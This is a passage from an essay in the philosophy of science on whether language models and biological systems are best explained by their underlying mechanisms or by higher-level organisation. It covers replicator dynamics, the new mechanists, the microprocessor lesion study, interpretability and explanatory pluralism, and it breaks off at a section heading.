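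The comparison between Play-Doh and WD-40 illustrates this. A base model that someone happens to use for advice would be like WD-40, because nobody has reworked it for that use, and only post-training makes it like Play-Doh.

The argument challenges anyone who would describe a model only as a "next-token predictor". If optimisation justifies saying that the model predicts tokens rather than just crunches numbers, further optimisation should justify higher-level descriptions too. The argument is less good at explaining what the model writes, because it makes a thing's function depend on its history, while a model's output depends on its current weights. If a chatbot's weights had come together by chance, it would have no function in this sense but would write the same text. Kitcher similarly asks whether atoms that happened to form the structure of a fruit-fly gene somewhere in space would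 count as a gene.

A model's function helps to explain why its weights are as they are, and it gives us a standard for saying that the model has gone wrong. But saying that a model answers questions because it is a question answerer is about as informative as saying that someone died because they took poison. We would still want to know what the training changed.

### What assembly leaves out

Grzankowski and colleagues' other argument is that explaining how something was put together doesn't explain all of its structure. They think reduction is tempting in both biology and AI because people assume that once we understand the building process, nothing is left to explain. In biology, the philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, whose interactions with the world determine how well the replicators do. Genes are replicators and organisms are interactors.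 Whether this shows that selection acts on organisms as well as genes is a separate dispute, but Grzankowski and colleagues take from it that we need to describe both the pieces and the organised whole. In language models, tokens are the pieces, and sentences and paragraphs are the wholes.

They support this by comparing a modern language model with a program that predicts each token from the one before it. Given "The keys to the cabinet", such a program uses only "cabinet" and is likely to continue with "is" rather than "are". A language model has components called attention heads, which let it use information from many earlier tokens, including "keys". Both programs use the same output procedure, but only the language model can write a coherent essay, so the procedure can't explain the difference.

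Grzankowski and colleagues attribute the difference to an "association network", meaning what the model has learned about how tokens relate to one another, including grammar and possibly meaning. This is plausible, but the presence of attention heads shows only that information about earlier tokens is available to the model. To find out whether the model has organised that information into something like grammar, researchers have to examine what the heads do.

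### Testing the analogy with evolution

Grzankowski and colleagues also claim "a deep formal connection" between reinforcement learning and evolution. They describe it only in words, but we can derive it for a simple learner.

Suppose a learner chooses among several responses. Response $i$ has weight $w_i$, the weights sum to $W$, and the learner chooses response $i$ with probability $p_i = w_i / W$. Each time it chooses response $i$, it receives a nonnegative payoff $u_i$ and adds it to $w_i$.

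If it chooses response $i$, then $p_i$ goes up by

$$\frac{w_i + u_i}{W + u_i} - \frac{w_i}{W} = \frac{u_i(1 - p_i)}{W + u_i}.$$

If it chooses some other response $j$, the total grows while $w_i$ stays the same, so $p_i$ goes down by

$$\frac{w_i}{W} - \frac{w_i}{W + u_j} = \frac{p_i u_j}{W + u_j}.$$

To get the average change, we multiply each of these by the probability that it happens. Once the total weight is much larger than any single payoff, we can replace $W + u_i$ and $W + u_j$ with $W$:

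$$E[\Delta p_i] \approx \frac{1}{W}\Big[p_i u_i (1 - p_i) - p_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_j u_j\Big] = \frac{1}{W}\, p_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}),$$

where $\bar{u} = \sum_j p_j u_j$ is the average payoff. A response therefore becomes more probable at a rate proportional to its current probability times the amount by which its payoff beats the average. For example, if two responses each have a weight of 50 and pay 1 and 0, the better one gains about 0.0025 in probability per round.

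This is the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, apart from the factor $1/W$, which makes learning slow down over time. In biology, $p_i$ is the share of a population of type $i$, and $u_i$ is that type's fitness. So the connection Grzankowski and colleagues describe holds for this kind of learner.

Pretraining is a different kind of learning. The model doesn't try out a token and get a reward. It sees the token that actually came next, and training raises that token's probability. Suppose that in one particular context token $i$ follows with frequency $q_i$ in the training text. A network turns a score $z_i$ for each token into a probability, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If we could adjust these scores directly, gradient descent, which changes them in the direction that most improves the training objective, would on average change each score in proportion to $q_i - p_i$. The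 probabilities would then change according to

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big[(q_i - p_i) - \sum_j p_j (q_j - p_j)\Big].$$

This resembles the replicator equation, with $q_i - p_i$ as a payoff that shrinks as the token becomes more probable and reaches zero when its probability matches its frequency in the text. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent of the time. A simple reinforcement learner that earns a point for each correct guess ends up producing "tea" almost every time, whereas pretraining settles at the same proportions as the text. In evolutionary terms, the simple learner is like a population that the fittest type takes over, while pretraining is like one in which each type does worse as it becomes more common, so several types survive.

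A bigger difference is that the simple learner has a separate weight for each response, while in a neural network the same weights affect the predictions in every context. Learning from one sentence therefore changes how the network handles others. This sharing lets a model write sensible sentences it has never seen, and nothing in the replicator equation corresponds to it.

The analogy fits post-training better, because there the model produces its own answers and receives rewards for them. A reward for a whole answer can depend on how well its parts fit together, much as an animal's survival depends on how well its organs work together. The match isn't exact even here, because ordinary gradient descent on the scores makes a good but rare response spread more slowly than the replicator equation predicts, and the network's weights are still shared.

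Even a perfect match would give limited support to the claim about organisation. The replicator equation describes how the shares of existing types change. It doesn't explain how the parts of a type fit together, and a type with an initial share of zero never appears. The equation can show an organised response spreading because it earns a high payoff, but explaining why the payoff is high requires examining the response itself.

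### Whether the association network is part of the mechanism

A defender of mechanisms can reply to the assembly argument that the association network is part of the mechanism that assembles the text, because it is in the model's weights and the model uses it every time it predicts a token. If so, the argument shows that neither the training objective nor the output procedure is enough to explain what a model writes, but it doesn't show that we need anything beyond the computation inside the network.

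Grzankowski and colleagues conflate the organisation of the text with the organisation of the network that writes it, and the comparison with biology hides this problem. Genes help to build an organism, and the organism, not a gene, escapes from a predator. A language model builds a text. The association network is part of the model, so it can't play the organism's role in Hull's distinction.

I think the reply succeeds against their argument as they state it, but it doesn't settle which description of the computation is best.

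A list of every weight in the baseball model would include whatever makes the model good at baseball, but would not identify it. If a second network had different weights but had learned the same relations between players, teams and dates, those relations would explain why both models can answer the same questions. This applies Kitcher's argument about chromosomes to networks, and it requires evidence that different networks learn the same organisation.

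### Levels of optimisation and a middle-level theory

Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in the Astral Codex Ten post, arguing that what a process produces needn't resemble the process. Evolution shaped the human genome, which gives us brains that learn from experience. According to predictive coding theory, brains learn largely by predicting what they will sense next. In AI, companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predicting sensations. Although evolution favoured reproduction, a monk can choose celibacy, and people doing sums think about carrying the one.

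This is a good reason not to infer a model's inner workings from its training objective, but it is weaker evidence about what those workings are. Alexander says they probably look like a model of the world, a guess that researchers have to check. His levels also differ from Putnam's and Kitcher's. They rank the processes that shaped a system, whereas a peg's shape and its particles are two descriptions of the same peg at the same time.

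Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, uses Marr's levels to make a more specific proposal. Calling a language model a pattern matcher, Kelly argues, is like calling a river "just gravity acting on water": it is true, but it doesn't explain why the river takes the course it does. Kelly finds three fuller accounts of language models and thinks that each leaves a gap:

- Accounts based on sequence prediction explain many of a model's errors but not its internal organisation.
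- Accounts based on circuits, which are small groups of components that do a particular job, explain single behaviours but not the system as a whole.
- Accounts that treat the model as something like a mind describe what it can do without saying how.

One of Kelly's examples of a circuit comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence about John and Mary breaks off as John hands something to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to 26 attention heads in seven groups, including heads that suppress wrong answers and heads that pass the right name to the output. Disabling the relevant heads removed the ability. This is much better evidence of organisation than the presence of attention heads alone, though it concerns one task in one small model.

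Kelly wants a "middle-level theory" that connects circuits like this to the training objective and the model's behaviour. It would have to explain why predicting text produces such rich internal representations, how circuits combine, when a representation affects the output, and why some abilities appear suddenly during training. To explain the rich representations, Kelly appeals to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a system can cope with a varied environment only if it has enough variety inside it. But a huge table of memorised sentences would also have a lot of variety, so the principle doesn't explain why a network would learn a reusable procedure instead. Kelly accepts that it leaves open what form the representations take.

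No such theory exists yet, so Kelly's case describes what an explanation would need but does not provide one. The case also draws on philosophers who define a mechanism by its parts, their activities and their organisation. By that definition, an account of how a model's circuits work together would be an account of its mechanism.

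## The view that organisation is part of the mechanism

The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, reject the choice between mechanism and organisation because they think a full mechanistic account already includes the organisation. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are things such as molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding or turning. On this view, someone who lists the parts but not where they are, in what order they act or how quickly has left out some of the mechanism.

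Povich and Craver point out in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* that two stacked toothpicks can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone. The whole can do more than the separate parts, but only what the parts can do when arranged that way. Nothing has to happen for a mousetrap to fire beyond its trigger going down, its catch sliding and its bar swinging across.

The new mechanists therefore agree with defenders of higher-level organisation that a list of parts explains little, and with defenders of the assembling mechanism that a description of the parts and how they work together leaves nothing out.

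### How a neuron passes on a signal

Many of the new mechanists' examples come from neuroscience. A neuron that receives chemicals called neurotransmitters at one end can release neurotransmitters at the other. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. The signal then passes through these steps:

1. Neurotransmitters bind to receptors on the cell's surface, which opens channels there. Positively charged sodium ions flow in and make the inside less negative.
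2. The change in voltage affects other sodium channels nearby. Each contains a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein with positive charges spaced evenly along it. The new voltage repels these charges, the corkscrew turns, and the channel opens.
3. More sodium enters, which opens more channels, and the change in voltage travels along the cell.
4. At the far end, the change opens calcium channels. Calcium enters, and small packets of neurotransmitter merge with the cell's membrane and empty their contents outside.

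The same molecules mixed together in a test tube wouldn't pass on a signal. The channels have to sit in the membrane, close enough for one to set off the next, and there has to be more sodium outside the cell than inside.

The corkscrew is a working part of the channel, the channel is a working part of the mechanism that changes the cell's voltage, and that mechanism is part of the larger one by which neurons communicate. The new mechanists use "levels" to mean this nesting of working parts within wholes. Machamer and colleagues say that each field stops breaking mechanisms down when it reaches parts it can take for granted. Molecular neurobiologists in 1999 usually stopped at molecules and ions, and rarely had a reason to go on to quantum physics.

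Povich and Craver note that these levels relate parts to wholes, unlike Marr's, which are levels of abstraction. An attention head is at a lower level than the language model it belongs to, but that ordering doesn't determine whether to describe the model by its weights or by the algorithm those weights carry out.

### Testing whether a part belongs

A neuron contains many things that play no role in signalling. Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for picking out the parts that do. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and making the whole perform that behaviour can change what the part does. Sodium channels meet both conditions, because blocking them stops the neuron from passing on signals, and stimulating the neuron makes them open.

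Suppose, as Franklin-Hall does, that the membrane vibrates slightly whenever neurotransmitters arrive. Stimulating the neuron changes the vibration, but the vibration has no effect on what the neuron releases. The vibration fails the first half of the test, so we have no reason to count it as part of the mechanism.

Passing the test is enough to make something part of the mechanism, but it isn't necessary. For example, the walls around an engine's pistons don't change while the engine runs, and removing a backup part may make no difference to the whole. Philosophers also disagree about what it means to intervene on a whole, since the only way to change its behaviour seems to be to change its parts. Craver answers that we can intervene on the whole by setting the inputs that start the mechanism, for instance by exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science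 reports that Baumgartner and Gebharter nevertheless consider the test incoherent.

A language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so changing a sentence halfway through an argument can change the conclusion, and changing the prompt can change that sentence. If we treat the model and its text as one system, the sentence passes both halves of the test, and the organisation of the unfinished text is part of the mechanism that produces the rest.

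### Explaining a behaviour rather than restating it

*Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) restates Kaplan and Craver's model-to-mechanism mapping rule as the requirement that a scientific model reveal some details of the underlying mechanism in order to explain how something works. At least some of the model's elements must correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the system.

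Saying that neurons release neurotransmitters when they receive them breaks the rule, because it only repeats what we wanted to explain. So does saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue" (a power to cause sleep). The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley did better by calculating the shape of a neuron's electrical signal from measured concentrations of ions, how easily ions cross the membrane at different voltages, and the laws of electrical circuits. These all correspond to something in the cell. The turning corkscrew explains what opens the channels, which the equations leave out.

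The rule applies only to explanations of how something works. The gas law relates a gas's temperature to its pressure and volume, so it helps explain why Anna's balloon popped when she heated it with a hair dryer. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, because that is part of what it states. Similarly, saying that a language model can reason doesn't explain how it reasons.

### Whether more detail is always better

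Critics often accuse the new mechanists of believing that every added detail improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this. Siegel and Craver say that the mapping rule requires some details, but not all, and doesn't rank models by how many they include. A model of memory that captures how the relevant neurons are organised, but omits what they consist of, still explains something.

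A mechanistic explanation needs only the relevant details. Kohar's *mechanistic explanatory texts* quotes Craver and Kaplan's definition of a complete mechanism as one that includes all and only the factors relevant to why P happened rather than P′. The exact concentration of sodium outside a neuron is relevant to why its voltage peaked at 50 millivolts rather than 30, but not to why it fired rather than stayed silent.

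The new mechanists also accept very abstract descriptions, which Machamer and colleagues call schemata. "DNA makes RNA, and RNA makes protein" omits most of the molecules involved but describes the mechanism in most species. For some viruses the schema is "RNA makes protein". This second schema is just as abstract but applies to far fewer cases, so leaving out detail doesn't by itself make an explanation more general.

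Kohar also quotes the philosopher Arnon Levy, who objects to calling Hodgkin and Huxley's model a mere "sketch" of a mechanism because he thinks the label ignores the benefits of deliberately leaving out structural detail. The relevance standard partly addresses this objection by giving a reason to leave out irrelevant details.

But the standard also brings the new mechanists closer to Putnam and Kitcher. Povich and Craver say that the electrical signal causes a neuron to release neurotransmitters. The precise arrangement of ions and channels makes a difference only through its effect on the voltage. Many arrangements could produce the same voltage, so the relevant cause is multiply realised, as defenders of higher-level organisation would expect. The remaining dispute in such cases is mostly about whether to call the higher-level cause part of the mechanism.

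### Which parts, and which level

Franklin-Hall objects that the new mechanists have not said how to tell good mechanistic explanations from bad ones. One could divide a neuron into four equal chunks and say that incoming neurotransmitters change the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases neurotransmitters. This account is true and describes organised parts that cause changes in one another, but nobody would accept it as a good explanation of how neurons work.

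Craver says that real parts should be detectable in several independent ways, useful for changing other things, present in normal conditions and fairly stable. Quarter-neurons meet all four criteria. They also pass the mutual manipulability test, since damaging any quarter can stop the signal and stimulating the neuron changes what every quarter does.

Franklin-Hall says that defining the right parts as the ones scientists use is like defining a species as whatever taxonomists call a species. That definition may pick out the right groups, but it doesn't explain what the taxonomists are getting right.

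An idea that Povich and Craver take from the social scientist Herbert Simon gives a better answer. Simon imagined two watchmakers who are often interrupted. One builds each watch in a single go and has to start again after every interruption. The other first builds small stable units, so when she is interrupted she loses only the unit she is working on. Simon concluded that evolved systems will probably also consist of units whose parts interact more with one another than with anything outside. An ion channel is such a unit, but a quarter-neuron is not, because ions cross the border between two quarters as easily as they move around within each one.

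This gives a reason to prefer channels to quarter-neurons, but it won't settle every case. Povich and Craver accept that some mechanisms have no such units between the smallest parts and the whole. A neural network could be one of these mechanisms, since training doesn't require different functions to be kept separate.

Franklin-Hall raises a similar problem about levels. Many new mechanists recommend explaining a behaviour by the parts one level down, and explaining those parts separately if needed. But if looking inside the neuron improves the explanation, it seems that looking inside the channels should improve it further, and so on down to atoms. The new mechanists can answer that atomic details usually make no difference to the behaviour, an answer Franklin-Hall criticises in separate work on proportionality. Even if the answer succeeds, one has to identify the right parts before saying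 which are one level down.

### A chip whose design is known

Neuroscientists struggle to check whether a method has found the right parts, because nobody knows the full answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand its design completely, and a simulation reproduces the state of each of its roughly 3,500 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

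They imitated a study of brain damage by disabling each transistor in turn, leaving it permanently on, and checking whether each game could still draw its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one, while 1,565 made no difference. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as helping to add numbers, and none is specialised for a game, but someone who didn't know the design might conclude from these results that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

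Other standard methods also produced results that looked informative:

- Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, even though they did not directly control it.
- Activity across regions of the chip had rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.
- A method that looks for influence by testing whether past activity in one region predicts later activity in another found some real connections. In Pitfall, however, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the registers, which store other numbers.
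- A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few patterns found the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. These are levels of mechanism in the new mechanists' sense, and the standard analyses did not recover them.

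The study supports the claim that a complete account of the organised parts leaves nothing out. The wiring diagram and the rule for how a transistor behaves were enough to run the games. The researchers had this account from the start, but they knew the chip contained adders because engineers had designed it that way, not because they had worked it out from the account.

The study also shows a limit of the mutual manipulability test, which can establish that a part contributes to a behaviour but not what the part does. If disabling a transistor stops Donkey Kong from starting, and starting Donkey Kong changes the transistor's activity, then the transistor is part of the mechanism that starts the game. It does not follow that starting Donkey Kong is the transistor's job.

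Organisation may still be recoverable from parts. Jonas and Kording simulated only ten seconds of each game, with nobody playing. They think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have controlled which instruction the chip was carrying out, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. They also warn against generalising too freely from chips to brains. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that we don't know whether a hierarchy of modules can describe the brain at all.

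### The same problem in neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Like Jonas and Kording, they can record and change anything inside the system, but they have no engineer's design to compare their results with. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that the field seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. It therefore also faces the problem of choosing parts. The obvious candidates, such as individual neurons, weights and attention heads, often don't have one clear role.

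Many researchers instead look for "features", patterns of activity that represent something the model tracks. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-describes the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The researchers' choices, such as the length of the list, affect how many features they find. One setting might produce a single feature for baseball, while another produces separate features for its players and its rules. Researchers call this feature splitting, and they have no principled way to decide which set is correct.

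Williams and colleagues question whether each network has one true set of parts, an assumption that makes feature splitting look like a failure. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating any one level as the only real one, and a broad feature and a narrow one could likewise both be real parts of the same network. Williams and colleagues suggest judging each way of dividing up a network by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. That may depend on our goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception.

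This partly answers Franklin-Hall. Knowing about a neuron's sodium channels helps in designing a drug that blocks its signals, whereas dividing the neuron into quarters does not. But the choice now depends on what we want to do as well as on the mechanism, so even if a full mechanistic account contains the organisation, that isn't enough to determine which part of the account to give.

Williams and colleagues also recommend studying a model's behaviour more carefully, including unusual cases and the ways it fails. This fits the chip example, where three complicated games were a poor guide to what single transistors did. GPT-4's trouble with unlikely sentences is useful evidence of this kind, because any proposed mechanism for how it decodes ciphers has to produce the same errors.

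Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, raise the further concern that features and circuits may look like the model's own concepts when the people explaining the model have supplied them. A label such as "baseball" might fit the examples researchers looked at and still misdescribe what the feature does. One way to test the label is to change the feature and see whether the model's answers change as the label predicts. Researchers have developed a more precise version of this approach, called causal abstraction.

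## The view that different questions need different levels

Williams and colleagues suggest that the best way to divide up a neural network depends on what we want to do with it. If so, the best level of explanation might depend on that too. Explanatory pluralists think it does, so they ask what someone wants to know before choosing between mechanism and organisation.

Pluralists disagree about how explanations at different levels fit together. Some hold that each question has its own best level, so an answer about hormones and an answer about evolution need not be combined. The philosopher of science Sandra Mitchell holds that scientists must integrate several levels to explain any particular case. Angela Potochnik, also a philosopher of science, rejects the idea of levels and thinks explanations differ in the causal patterns they describe.

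### One behaviour, four questions

Biologists contributed a lot to the idea that each question has its own level. In 1961 Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, which explain how an organism does something, from ultimate causes, which explain why it evolved to do it. Two years later Nikolaas Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, listed four kinds of question. Mitchell, in *Why integrative pluralism?*, applies them to the division of labour among social insects. Young honeybee workers do jobs inside the nest, such as cleaning and raising the brood, while older ones forage. We might ask why a three-week-old worker is collecting nectar rather than cleaning.

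| Tinbergen's question | Mayr's category | Answer for the honeybee |
|---|---|---|
| What mechanism produces the behaviour? | Proximate | Hormones and cues from her surroundings prompt her to forage |
| How does it develop? | Proximate | Workers move from indoor to outdoor jobs as they age |
| What is it for? | Ultimate | Dividing the work makes the colony more efficient, which helps it survive and reproduce |
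| How did it originate? | Ultimate | Division of labour arose several times in the history of social insects, under conditions that biologists try to identify |

The biologist Paul Sherman concluded that two explanations compete only if they answer the same one of these questions. A hormonal explanation of foraging competes with other accounts of the mechanism, but not with an account of the colony's efficiency. Sherman called the questions "levels of analysis", though they don't match levels of size, part and whole, or abstraction. A bee's development takes longer than the action of her hormones, for example, but it isn't larger than the hormones and doesn't contain them as parts.

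### Where Mayr's line blurs

Mitchell (2003), in *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism*, warns that this scheme can encourage scientists to work in isolation. Workers in a bee colony change jobs as the colony's needs change, so a bee's behaviour depends on the colony's state as well as her age. Someone who studied only the hormones would miss part of what controls those hormones.

Development is the clearest case where Mayr's proximate and ultimate questions overlap. Natural selection can't favour a variant that hasn't appeared yet. Brigandt, in *Explanation in Biology*, gives the example of the jaw, which evolved in fish whose ancestors had none. To explain its origin, biologists need fossils and a family tree to establish the order of the changes, and developmental biology to explain how embryos came to build something new. Mayr defined how an embryo grows as a proximate matter,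 but here it is part of the answer to an ultimate question. Development also affects which variants are likely to work. When a limb grows longer, its muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to match, so longer limbs can evolve without a separate mutation in each.

Causes can also run in a circle. A beaver's brain and muscles produce a dam, the dam creates a pond, and the pond affects which beavers survive to reproduce.

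We can ask how a beaver builds a dam without asking why dam-building evolved, so Mayr's distinction between the two questions still holds. But it is a mistake to assume that each question has a separate set of causes.

### Why higher levels are not simply more general

Putnam and others defended higher-level explanations partly because they apply to more cases. Potochnik (2010), in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived*, accepts this for Putnam's peg. The geometric explanation covers every case that the particle explanation covers, because a peg with exactly those particles must have that shape, and it also covers pegs of the same shape with other particles. But Potochnik argues that the explanations scientists actually give are rarely related in this way.

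Her main example is evolution. A phenotypic explanation cites an organism's observable traits and the reasons its environment favours them. One such model explains when in life organisms start to reproduce, and it applies to a vast array of species whose genes differ. A genetic explanation describes how selection and inheritance change the frequencies of genes. One such model explains how an advantageous trait spreads when two genes influence it, whatever makes the trait advantageous. If $H$ is the set of cases that the phenotypic model covers and $L$ is the set that the genetic model covers, then

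$$H \not\subset L \quad \text{and} \quad L \not\subset H.$$

Each model applies to cases that the other doesn't, so neither is simply more general.

Genes alone don't determine traits. The rest of the organism, its environment and sometimes other organisms also matter, so a list of genes is not a more detailed description of a trait. Potochnik makes the same point about buying a chocolate bar from a vending machine. A stranded explorer who throws her money to the wind just as her companion hands her the last bar hasn't bought it, because a purchase also depends on facts about the people involved and on other people treating the money as valuable.

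Potochnik also denies that we should always prefer the more general explanation. The most general explanation of why a room went dark would be that someone switched off the light, the bulb burned out, someone drew the curtains, a storm was gathering, or any other possible cause occurred. This explanation covers every case but tells us almost nothing about why this particular room went dark.

Which details we can leave out depends on what we want to know, and Potochnik thinks that stating a contrast isn't enough to specify what we want to know. A developmental biologist and an evolutionary biologist can both ask why humans have large brains rather than small ones. We could make the developmental biologist's question more precise by asking why human embryos grow large brains, given their genes, but Potochnik regards this as a covert way of saying which causes interest us. Even if we treat it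 as a new question, the original contrast didn't tell us which explanation to give.

Her argument has less force for a neural network, because the weights determine which algorithm the network carries out, and different sets of weights can produce the same algorithm. The weights and the algorithm are therefore related more like the peg's particles and its shape than like genes and traits.

### Patterns instead of levels

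In a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's volume, Potochnik argues that explanations don't come in levels. The scarlet ibis is bright red, while its close relative the white ibis is white. One explanation is that the scarlet ibis can process carotenoid pigments, another is that a particular protein in its blood carries them, and a third is that bright colours attract mates. The first connects the ibis with many other colourful birds, the second with peculiarities of its own metabolism, and the third with other animals that have showy displays. Attracting mates doesn't consist of pigment chemistry, so it makes little sense to place it a level above that chemistry.

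Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira, in *Patterns in cognitive phenomena and pluralism of explanatory styles*, make a similar argument about crime. The philosopher John Bickle claimed that poverty can influence behaviour only if it affects brain chemistry. They reply that even if poverty does affect brain chemistry, the chemical changes are effects of poverty and not parts of it. On their view, an explanation describes a causal pattern, meaning what the outcome depends on and in what range of circumstances.

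Ranking explanations by size doesn't work well either. Potochnik points out that the spread of an oak population depends on squirrels carrying off the seeds. But oaks also evolved to produce their seeds in occasional large bursts, and it takes a whole population of squirrels to eat enough seeds to cause this. Individuals and populations of both species interact, so we can't put the oaks at one level and the squirrels at another.

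Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira accept that wholes have parts and that explanations occasionally match this part-whole structure, as when ion channels explain a neuron's signal. Their examples show that the word "level" is often misleading, but they don't show how often.

### Causal information that detail leaves out

The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that everything in biology depends on lower-level facts, but he defends higher-level explanations in evolutionary biology for two reasons. The first is multiple realisation, which he considers most important for evolution on the largest scale. The second is that a higher-level explanation sometimes preserves information about causes, or about what would have happened in other circumstances, that a lower-level one loses. He considers this most important for explaining traits as adaptations.

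A complete record of the mutations that spread among the ancestors of dolphins would show how dolphins became streamlined, but not that other mutations would probably have led to much the same shape. Water slows down a badly shaped swimmer whatever its genes are, so different mutations can be selected for the same effect. Ichthyosaurs, a group of extinct marine reptiles, evolved a similar shape independently, which is some evidence for this.

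Simulating the dolphins' history many times with different mutations might recover the missing information. But, as with Kitcher's chromosomes, we would still have to say what the cases had in common, which here is the animals' shape and the water.

A detailed account doesn't have to lose this information. Currie and Sterelny (2017) note that someone might tell the story of how the First World War began to show that it was inevitable. Such a story covers both what happened and what would have happened if events had gone differently. Some outcomes depend heavily on the details. In *Contingency and History*, Sterelny (2016) contrasts robust courses of human history with fragile ones. If a small change would have led to a different outcome, the exact sequence of events is a large part of the explanation.

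### Whether scientists should combine the levels

According to Mitchell, models of different causes don't conflict, because each describes what one cause would do if nothing else interfered. In a real bee colony the causes act together, and only one account of how they combined can be true. That account may not apply to other species. One model explains division of labour by genetic differences among workers, without any bee directing the others. It suits honeybees but often not ants, because most ant colonies have very little genetic diversity, though biologists have found a leaf-cutting ant species with nearly as much as honeybees.

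Mitchell doesn't think there is a single method for combining explanations. Ecologists can't add up the influences on a lake the way physicists add up the forces on an object. In Lake Erie, invading zebra mussels, falling phosphorus, toxic pollution and fishing all affect the fish. Plankton don't respond in simple proportion to light, temperature and nutrients, so averages for a whole basin of the lake give the wrong answer. A model that accounts for all of this may not work for another lake.

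Deulofeu and Suárez (2023), in *Pluralism and Complexity Without Integration?*, doubt that scientists should always aim for integration. They give three kinds of case:

- **Bone fractures.** Bones contain a stiff outer tissue and a spongy network of struts, and changes in this structure help explain why some people's bones break easily. At a much smaller scale, bone consists of sheets of crystals, collagen and water. Models at that scale give the same density for young people, old people and people with osteoporosis, so adding them wouldn't help.
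- **Stem cells.** Experimenters want to know which molecules let a stem cell renew itself or turn into another kind of cell. A smaller group of modellers looks for general principles in abstract networks. Each group rejects the other's work as a poor explanation.
- **Networks.** Systems as different as ecosystems and the World Wide Web can have the same mathematical structure. Deulofeu and Suárez suggest that in some of these systems the organisation of the whole does all the causal work and the parts do none.

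Mitchell could accept the first case, since she has said that someone who wants to eliminate malaria may only need to drain the swamps, not study how sickle cells affect the infection. The smaller scale is irrelevant to some questions about bones but matters to others. In brittle bone disease, for example, the fault usually lies in the collagen.

The stem-cell case shows that two groups disagree about what an explanation should do, which makes integration unlikely but not impossible. The argument about networks is the weakest. If ecosystems and the web behave alike, the kind of parts they have may not matter, but the parts can still have effects, since removing enough species or web pages would change the network. Deulofeu and Suárez themselves call this part of their argument schematic.

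Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira worry instead that adding more causes can hide the pattern a researcher is looking for. Someone managing Lake Erie needs to combine the causes, while someone studying what zebra mussels do to lakes in general may do better to leave most of them out. Brigandt's conclusion is the most plausible one. Scientists should integrate explanations when a problem requires it, as the origin of the jaw does, but many other problems don't require it.

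### Whether anything goes

If researchers' interests decide which explanation is best, pluralism seems to permit any explanation anyone likes. Astrologers, for example, could explain crime by the planets because the planets interest them. Mitchell says the philosopher Paul Feyerabend endorsed every method as equally good, and she rejects this view as firmly as she rejects reductionism.

The objection confuses choosing a question, which depends on researchers' interests, with answering it correctly, which depends on how the world is. Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira accordingly require the causal pattern an explanation describes to be both responsible for the outcome and relevant to the research. Astrology fails the first requirement, because the planets don't affect who commits crimes. Scientific explanations can fail it too. Biologists have linked juvenile hormone to bees' change of jobs,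 but if bees without it began foraging at the usual age, the hormone wouldn't explain the timing, however much it interested biologists.

The second requirement is partly factual. Researchers have linked a genetic variant to taking up smoking, but Potochnik and Sanches de Oliveira think that studying other questions would do much more for public health. Whether studying this variant helps reduce smoking is largely a factual matter. It is harder to determine from the facts which aims we should have.

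Some scientific disputes are partly about aims. In *Three kinds of adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes the testable claim that natural selection has unique causal powers from the claim that the apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology. Two biologists could agree about everything selection does and still disagree about the second claim.

It can also be unclear what makes an answer correct. Brigandt points out that scientists use models with assumptions they know are false, and that two useful models of the same thing can make incompatible assumptions. For example, some models of evolution treat a population as infinite, which removes the effects of chance, while others treat it as finite. A pluralist can reply that only the conclusion has to be true, such as that chance matters little in a population of a given size. But we would still have to decide how much an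 explanation can distort before it stops explaining.

Explanatory pluralism is compatible with one kind of reductionism. In another chapter of Robertson and Wilson's volume, Alexander Franklin agrees that scientists need models at many scales but argues that smaller-scale facts explain why the larger-scale models work. If he is right, lower levels have a special role even when they don't give the best answer to a particular question.

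Finally, we can separate questions from answers and still not know whether two explanations address the same question. Biologists and philosophers disagree about this even for natural selection, which some describe as acting on genes and others on organisms.

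## Genes or organisms: whether two levels give rival explanations

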